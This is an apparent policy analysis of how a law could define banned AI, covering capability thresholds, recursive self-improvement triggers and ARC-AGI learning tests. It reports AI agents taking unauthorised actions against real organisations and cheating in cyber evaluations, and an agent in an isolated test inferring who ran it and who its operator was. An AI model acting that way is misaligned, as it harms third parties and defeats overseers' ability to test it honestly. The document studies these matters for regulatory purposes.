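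A law could set a dangerous-cluster threshold by prohibiting models that cross one of these lines or a combination of them. A ban at OpenAI's Critical cyber line would cover GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI has already provided much of the evidence that the model crosses it. Whether that ban is too broad depends on its purpose. Astra can attack networks, but people also use it for ordinary office work, and OpenAI released it after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. A ban that required both hacking and expert persuasion would cover fewer models, but someone would have to test the same model for both.

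The main risk of acting too late comes from abilities the drafters left out. OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracked in April 2025, 14 months before the results with the debate champions. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Both companies had plenty of expert advice, yet they disagreed about whether to track the ability.

A threshold can also come too late because other developers catch up. AISI found that models anyone can download had trailed the best closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. Haigh expects downloadable models with abilities comparable to Astra's, which nobody could recall, during 2027.

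Hacking is easier to test safely than most hazardous abilities, because testers can build an isolated network and see whether a model breaks in. These tests still carry some risk. The Hugging Face breach began with a cyber evaluation, and AISI has disclosed that its agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It disabled internet access for Zero Energy, which removes the most obvious way for a model to get out. Testers could not safely give a model the equipment to make a pathogen, so they have to rely on harmless substitutes like those in the trial with novices.

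### The Sobel bill's outcome definition

The British bill's definition depends on serious damage to national security, not on a list of abilities that might omit a new danger. A system's poor performance at a task such as spreadsheet work would be irrelevant unless the damage required that task.

Whether it would cover today's models is unclear. If an AI tool disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, prosecutors could argue that the tool had rendered part of the government ineffective. The defence could reply that payments continued and that a few days without some online services is not serious damage to national security. The NCSC treats human attackers, AI models and the software that connects them as one threat, but a court would also have to decide how much of the damage the model could do by itself.

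Under an outcome definition, whether a model is legal also depends on how well the authorities defend themselves. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging AI capabilities by whether they change existing risks, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. A model could be illegal in March, when a tenth of police networks are vulnerable to it, and legal in May, after the police have repaired them. Legislators could prevent this by specifying a standard set of defences, perhaps a simulated network like Zero Energy with live staff added, and updating it every few years.

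An outcome definition could trigger too late if prosecutors had to wait for convincing proof. No one can run an experiment in which an AI overthrows a government, so experts would have to test parts of a takeover plan and estimate the rest. Suppose a plan has five stages, and tests show a 95% chance of success at each of four. The untested stage depends on how real officials would respond, and its chance of success could be anywhere from 1% to 90%. The whole plan's chance of success would then be between 0.8% and 73%, which would give a jury little basis for a verdict. A regulator could refuse permission because of the 73%, but one that refused whenever the top of the range was high would also stop many harmless systems.

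### The Sanders–Casar danger clause

The American bill's danger test, which is an alternative to its comparison with people, covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. According to the sponsors' description in Common Dreams, AI that could overthrow the federal government would meet this test, even though most people live under other governments.

Even so, the clause sets a much higher bar than the British bill, and today's models almost certainly don't meet it. The Associated Press's "plan and execute" version may be narrower still. A system that helped generals carry out a coup might not qualify if the generals did the planning.

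Waiting for proof would be worst here, because the first convincing demonstration could be a catastrophe that leaves no chance to respond. Testing has the same problem as under the Sobel bill, and more stages would go untested. The clause is useful mainly because it states the law's purpose and because its "or" covers a system that is dangerous but does not exceed people across most domains.

| Design | Covers today's models? | Risk of triggering too late | Can anyone test it safely? |
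|---|---|---|---|
| Named clusters, such as OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | Yes, GPT-6 Astra | High for abilities missing from the list | Partly, in isolated networks |
| Sobel bill's outcome definition | Unclear | Moderate if a regulator can act on estimates, high if a court needs proof | Only some stages |
| Sanders–Casar danger clause | Almost certainly not | Very high without other triggers | Only some stages, and fewer of them |

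Both bills also restrict precursor abilities such as hacking or deception, so in practice they combine a danger test with named clusters of abilities. This makes the danger test less important, since a model would usually acquire the precursors before it met that test. If the precursors are defined too broadly, however, they determine what the law prohibits.

When a model is tested during development matters as much as how the test is worded. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so a rule that applied only just before release would have missed it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

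### The case for keeping breadth

Supporters of an all-tasks threshold could reply that generality is itself dangerous. A protein-folding program is far better than people at its job, but its developers know what kind of output it will produce. A general system can respond to an obstacle in ways its developers did not consider. In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, drawing on several fields of computing. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

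General systems also have abilities that nobody thought to list. According to a summary on AISI's blog, an AI agent that AISI placed in an isolated test environment worked out which organisation was running it, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed some of AISI's recent research activities. This ability could help a system notice that it was being tested, but a list that covered only hacking and biological weapons would omit it. Such a list would also omit the ability of hundreds of agents to organise themselves through a message board.

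These examples support requiring breadth, but not superiority at nearly everything. The Astra models already have enough general knowledge to find a route that AISI had not planned, though they still perform worse than people at many tasks. Tracking a system's floor, as Morris and colleagues suggest, would help show when it had enough breadth to find such routes.

A rule could therefore require a hazardous ability plus moderate breadth, such as matching the average adult at half the tasks on a list. It would cover a general model that was also an expert hacker, but exempt a program that only scans software for flaws. As with Aguirre's Tool AI, the exemption makes more sense if the main worry is losing control of AI rather than criminals misusing it.

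The choice of tasks and weights would cause fewer problems with a 50% threshold than with a 95% one. The year 5 system would exceed 50% whether the rule counted tasks or working time. A developer could bring the share of tasks it passes below half only by splitting each failed task into 12, and a judge would probably notice.

A ban could also cover systems for their breadth alone, as the Sanders–Casar bill does. It would then apply to a system that exceeded people across most domains even without proof that the system was dangerous, which matters if nobody has tested its most dangerous ability.

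## Automated AI research as an early trigger

Skill at AI research may deserve its own trigger because a system that had it could help its developer fix its other weaknesses. Skill at hacking, by contrast, would not make a model better at negotiation. The time between a system excelling at AI research and surpassing humans at nearly everything might therefore be short.

In year 5 of the 200-task example, the system needs six more wins to cross a 95% threshold, which would take two years at the old pace of research. If the system doubled that pace, it would cross the threshold in one year. At ten times the pace, it would take about ten weeks, barely long enough for a regulator to finish a set of tests.

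This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" could help design its successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that researchers, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can together form a feedback loop, without any one program rewriting its own code.

### The feedback loop

One round of the loop has four steps:

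1. A developer trains a model and puts it to work on AI research.
2. The model writes code, runs experiments and suggests ideas, so the company gets more research done.
3. The extra research produces better training methods, though with diminishing returns, since researchers usually find the easiest ideas first.
4. The developer uses those methods to train a better model, which starts the next round.

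Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that acceleration depends on multiplying the elasticities around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In a simplified version with two links, let a be the percentage rise in research output from a 1% better model, and b the percentage improvement in the next model from 1% more research output:

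r = a × b

If r is above 1, each round brings a bigger improvement than the last, and if r is below 1, the improvements shrink and the loop dies out by itself. With b at 0.5, for example, the improvements grow only if a is above 2, so a 10% better model must raise research output by more than 20%. The next table starts from a 10% improvement and keeps b at 0.5.

| Round | Improvement if a is 1.6 (r = 0.8) | Improvement if a is 2.4 (r = 1.2) |
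|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 20.7% |
| Total after five rounds | 38% | 100% |

In the first case the total would never pass about 63%, however many rounds followed. In the second it would keep growing faster.

Real developers also add staff and computers every year. If those alone would improve models at a rate g₀, and r stays constant below 1, the rate with the loop running settles at:

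g = g₀ / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop, although the loop can't sustain itself. At r = 0.8, it is five times as fast. A company could therefore measure a doubling while r was still well below 1, and a modest further rise in r would then have a much larger effect. A doubling is therefore more useful as a warning than as proof that AI improvement has become self-sustaining.

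In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from existing data and concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, because AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at most economically valuable work. This possibility is the best reason to doubt that automating AI research would quickly lead to general superiority. AI's inability to remember what it learns on the job looks like a research problem, which an automated AI researcher might solve. But faster research on training methods would not supply unwritten knowledge, such as what a veteran laboratory scientist has learned from experience.

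### Figures from the companies

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

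OpenAI's *Research acceleration* claimed in the same month that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would take a few days to finish. This claim too rests on OpenAI's own measurement. People still set the research priorities, and according to Help Net Security, agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

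*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a test run outside the AI companies. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Still, the agents' good engineering and weak research judgment fit METR's finding that models do worse at tasks requiring judgment.

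### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test scores for released and unreleased models, its computing power, its staffing and its employee surveys. They also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

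METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

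The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

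Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why employees might work many times faster while models improve only twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If each had supplied half of earlier progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double:

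(1 + 3) / 2 = 2

Finding better methods also takes both labour and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra computers, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. She therefore estimates that labour had to become four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now, because ideas get harder to find. This is close to the employees' 12, but the match is weak support for either number because the polls were casual and different assumptions could change her result a great deal.

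### Company thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, already has a trigger of this kind. According to Cotra, the trigger in the July 2026 version is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than more computers or other inputs.

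Anthropic's view of whether it had met the threshold changed within three months. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

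According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet it. The two statements are consistent because the policy covers both expected and observed progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the company's earlier estimates of the speed-up.

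| Date in 2026 | Finding about Anthropic | Who made the judgment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Threshold not reached | Anthropic | 80,000 Hours |
| September | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times | Anthropic | thezvi |
| By early November | Speed-up of about 1.7 times | Anthropic | thezvi |
| 5 November | Speed-up of 1.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's data | Infobae |
| 10 November | Threshold met, because of expected models | Anthropic | Zinner |

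Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold when METR published its report. That is a reasonable reading, but METR compared current progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If those months were unusually slow, as METR suspects they may have been, the speed-up would be smaller by the policy's measure.

Crossing the line does not stop Anthropic's research. The company planned to have better protection against theft of its models by then, and to monitor everything in its own AI development. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a higher "Critical" line for self-improvement. A model would cross it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by helping the company sustain, for several months, a pace at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. In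 the formula above, a fivefold speed-up corresponds to an r of 0.8.

### Share, speed or benchmarks

A law could limit the share of a company's AI research that AI leads, for example to 50%. Anthropic would have been at about half that limit in August. But the company decides what "leads" means, and the share can overstate or understate how much AI speeds up research. AI could lead 90% of a laboratory's routine experiments without speeding up its progress much. It could also double the pace of research while leading very little of it, and METR learned that Anthropic's researchers mostly use their models as assistants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that more AI participation doesn't demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

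The speed-up is closer to what a ban should prevent. But if the legal limit were twice the earlier pace, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would include that limit, so the estimate could not establish whether Anthropic had broken the law. The estimate also took about a year of test results to produce, so by the time officials could prove a doubling, the company would have had the models that caused it for months.

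The evidence is also held inside the companies. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump with the Mythos models. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of three unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

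A regulator could inspect such evidence in confidence, as tax inspectors do with company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could measure and share publicly, which would make it easier to check the regulator's conclusions. But a company facing a ban would have a strong incentive to choose benchmarks that showed slow progress, so the regulator would need to choose the benchmarks.

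Benchmarks are the easiest trigger to apply to a single model, but models quickly saturate them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI can rerun the code and data behind a published paper and get the same results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. A law that used this test as its trigger would already have taken effect, even though the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could not produce results that the original authors would accept.

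*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) suggests a more direct measure of the loop. A system produces "recursive gain" if it helps build a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. A regulator could give successive models the same research problem and computers, then compare the results. Several gains in a row would be better evidence of a loop than any one score. But as with testing for easy repairs, inspectors would risk building what the ban forbids, so they would have to use small models.

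| Possible trigger | Position in late 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads half of a company's research | Anthropic was at 26% in August | The company defines "leads" |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic says it has met its version | Wide margins of error and secret data |
| A model passes research benchmarks | Met for reproducing published results | High scores don't prove original research |
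| AI builds its successor without people | Not yet possible, according to Amodei | Does not cover research that AI only assists |

### Bans and waiting periods

The American bill targets automated AI research itself. Casar told reporters that it is aimed at "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. In the sponsors' release, as reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, he said the bill would halt the capacity for AI "to develop new AI instead of humans". If courts read "instead of humans" strictly, a company could use AI assistants to double its pace without breaking the rule. The bill's precursor list might still cover such a company, as might the British draft's separate offence of automated AI research.

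A ban on all AI help with AI research would be too broad. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* shows how much ordinary software work such a ban would affect at one company. The same coding assistant can write a training program or a shop's website, so banning the tool would affect millions of programmers who don't work on AI development. A narrower rule would apply only to companies training the most capable models, and only when they use AI to improve their next model.

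Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule of this kind on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes AI that assists developers from AI that builds its successor without human involvement, and calls for a legal "speed limit" to prevent the second. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend this period.

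Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of models after full self-improvement begins, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days.

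Even those totals overstate the delay, because the company could keep using the previous model during each wait. A developer could also avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "much more capable" than the one before. The exemption for safety work would need policing too, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher. A waiting period would still give testers time with each model before the company used it to develop the next, a right they don't have now.

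*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Casar responded to Amodei by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

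### Computing power and the draft agreement

A trigger for automated research would matter less if something other than labour limited progress. The Next Web reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the company found that human review had become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

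1 / [ (1 − p) + p / s ]

Making 80% of the work ten times as fast makes the whole only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole would be at most five times as fast.

Computing power for experiments could be a similar constraint, as could the time they take. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites work by the economist Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, on how limits to working in parallel could delay rapid progress even after AI has automated research. Even a thousand AI researchers can't start an experiment that depends on the result of one still running. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in that conclusion.

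If computing power is the constraint, limiting it would slow the loop without anyone having to decide who is doing the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold that triggers the pause in the American bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

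Scher and colleagues don't think these limits are enough, because better algorithms make a model trained with the same amount of computing more capable. By Cotra's formula, a hundredfold increase in research labour would produce ten times the output even with no extra computers. The treaty therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It aims to halt progress before any system can automate AI research.

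These limits would apply whether people or AI did the research, so they avoid the question of which research AI "leads". They would also stop human scientists from doing some work that might have been harmless, though Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted. Enforcing them would be harder than finding large collections of chips, because much research on algorithms needs only a small team and a modest number of computers.

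Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. That could work while a secret project needs dozens of researchers, any of whom might talk. A project that had automated most of its research would need fewer people and so have fewer potential witnesses.

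## Learning ability as an alternative threshold

A limit on how quickly a system learns new tasks would not require counting the tasks at which it already beats people. Testers would give the system a new task and measure how much practice it needed to perform well. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed the best-known measure of this kind.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill. A chess program may play well because programmers wrote good strategies into it, or because it practised on millions of games. Neither shows that it could learn a different game. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the ARC-AGI tests, quotes his alternative, which defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The scope is the range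 of tasks that the assessor cares about, and the definition also takes account of:

- priors, meaning what the system knows before it starts
- experience, meaning the practice and data it gets
- generalisation difficulty, meaning how much of the solution the practice leaves the system to work out for itself.

A simplified version of Chollet's formula for one task is:

efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

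Of two systems with the same priors and the same experience, the more intelligent is the one that ends up with more skill.

Suppose three programs learn an unfamiliar board game, and each then wins 80% of its games against the same opponent. The game's generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The table gives each program's priors and experience in arbitrary units of information.

| Program | Priors | Experience | Win rate | Efficiency |
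|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 80% | 80 × 0.5 / 200 = 0.2 |
| B | 100 | 9,900 | 80% | 80 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.004 |
| C | 9,900 | 100 | 80% | 80 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.004 |

A learned the game 50 times as efficiently as B, which needed far more practice. C practised as little as A, but only because its programmers had written most of the strategy into it. A threshold based on counting tasks would treat all three alike. If the organisers changed the rules of the game, A would probably regain its skill much sooner than the others.

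*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. A ban could use the measure without settling that question, as long as efficient learning is a good warning sign of the systems legislators want to prevent.

### The first two ARC-AGI tests

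Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 along with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving them requires only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. This is meant to keep priors and experience small and similar for everyone, so that the score mostly reflects efficiency.

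People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, but AI systems made slow progress for years. The winner of a 2020 competition scored 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the next version, reports that developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold by early 2024, but the best score stayed around 34%.

ARC-AGI scores rose quickly once models could work through a problem at length before answering. According to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000. The leading models of late 2026 score 98.5%.

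ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It used the same kind of grids as the first test, but the rules took more steps to find. People needed about five minutes per puzzle. One version of o3 that scored 53% on the first test got only 3% on the second, and *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything below 5% as noise. By December 2025 ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%.

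Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation's paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would cover most kinds of rule the test could contain. Keeping the official puzzles secret would not help much, because they resembled the public ones.

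The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC-AGI uses that numbering, but the foundation's instructions to the model mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. The model had therefore almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material in training, though this does not show how much of its score came from practice. Chollet's formula counts such practice as experience, which lowers the result, but the test score does not account for it.

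### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, uses simple turn-based video games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the release, expected the scoring to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

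The score for each level depends on the number of moves. If h is the number that a fairly good human player needed and a is the number the AI needed, then:

level score = (h / a)²

An AI that takes 100 moves on a level where the person took 10 scores 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap stops one very fast level from distorting the total. Only moves count, so the time a model spends thinking between them doesn't affect its score.

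The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, but it could keep a game if as few as two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, as the best frontier score at release. Researchers used three of the public games to develop programs that guided the model, then tested them on the rest. With these programs, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of the other games but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation therefore decided that official scores should come from models without software written for the test.

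Newer models at first did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%, though it was then among the strongest models at office work.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter, which lets a model use its own company's features for managing memory.

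The main difference is what the model retains between moves. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. With the adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning, and OpenAI's software condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of its history. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score to 38.3%.

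Memory also mattered more than effort for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is misleading because the two models had different memory arrangements. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

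The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter is probably better for comparing a model with people, since the human testers did not forget their reasoning after each move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' objection that Astra's top score relied on software that rival developers could not use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet had addressed a similar objection in July. He ruled out software made for the test but accepted general settings that any customer could use, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

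With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity on this measure. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they are much simpler than the real world.

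Astra used its moves efficiently but was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each one completed.

Several models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers scores up to 20 November, does not list the harness used for each score. It does give Astra's adapter score, so the other recent scores near 100% probably came from an adapter too.

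| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | The Next Web |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 97.72% | ARC Prize |
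| November | GPT-6.2 | Not given | 100.00% | ARC Prize |

Smaller models remain far behind on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, so a high score on the oldest test is now weak evidence of how well a model learns an unfamiliar game.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, also want to measure learning instead of counting skills, but they reject people as the standard. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal for AI research. A system has it if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

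Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to dispute the claim that human intelligence is general because people can learn to specialise in anything. Even Magnus Carlsen, who shows roughly how far human learning can go in chess, plays poorly beside a modern computer. They conclude that people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution and poorly to many others, so AI researchers should not treat human ability as the model of generality.

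Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which covers every computable environment. They think a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's time and memory are limited, and that within those limits they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

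That may be right about the word "general", but it matters less for a ban, because legislators who want people to keep control of AI have a good reason to compare it with people, however narrow human abilities are.

The definition would also bring back some of the problems of an all-tasks threshold. It refers to "any task humans can do", but no amount of learning would let a system exceed a person who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. For other tasks, it covers only those with "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined, so someone would still have to decide which of those qualify. They also expect separate specialised systems to work better than one system that does everything, so a company could own a set of systems that together met the definition although none did alone.

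Speed and efficiency can also rank systems differently. In the board game example, B needed 50 times as much information as A overall, but it might finish learning first if it could play thousands of games a second. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome learning through large numbers of simulated attempts, while Chollet's formula penalises it. If a ban is meant to give people time to react, the hours a system takes to learn matter more than the number of attempts it needs. But the number of attempts matters more for skills that a system can practise only in the real world, such as negotiating with officials, because each failure takes time and may alert someone.

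### A learning threshold in a ban

The strongest argument for a learning threshold is that it could apply to a system before the system closes its gaps. In year 5 of the 200-task example, the system needs six more wins to cross a 95% threshold. Suppose two systems are in this position, and one can learn each missing task with a week of practice while the other needs a year. If they learn one task at a time, the first will cross the threshold in six weeks and the second in six years. A 95% rule treats them alike in year 5, but a learning threshold could already cover the first. Removal cost also distinguishes them, but it includes work that people do on a system, whereas a learning test measures what the system can do for itself.

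A regulator would not need an official list of cognitive tasks either. It could write new tasks for every test, so a developer could not neglect particular entries on a list or argue about how to split them. Somebody would still have to decide what kinds of task to write, because Chollet's definition depends on a chosen scope of tasks. The ARC-AGI games involve no language and no other people. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on them, but GPT-6.2 Astra had not learned to load a washing machine in the robot benchmark after five practice runs. Efficient learning on one kind of task may therefore not carry over to another.

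Measuring learning ability is especially relevant to a ban intended to protect jobs. Toner suggests that AI as adaptable as people could cause massive and irrecoverable job loss. Workers whose tasks disappear can usually move to new ones, but moving would no longer protect them if AI learned the new tasks as quickly as they did.

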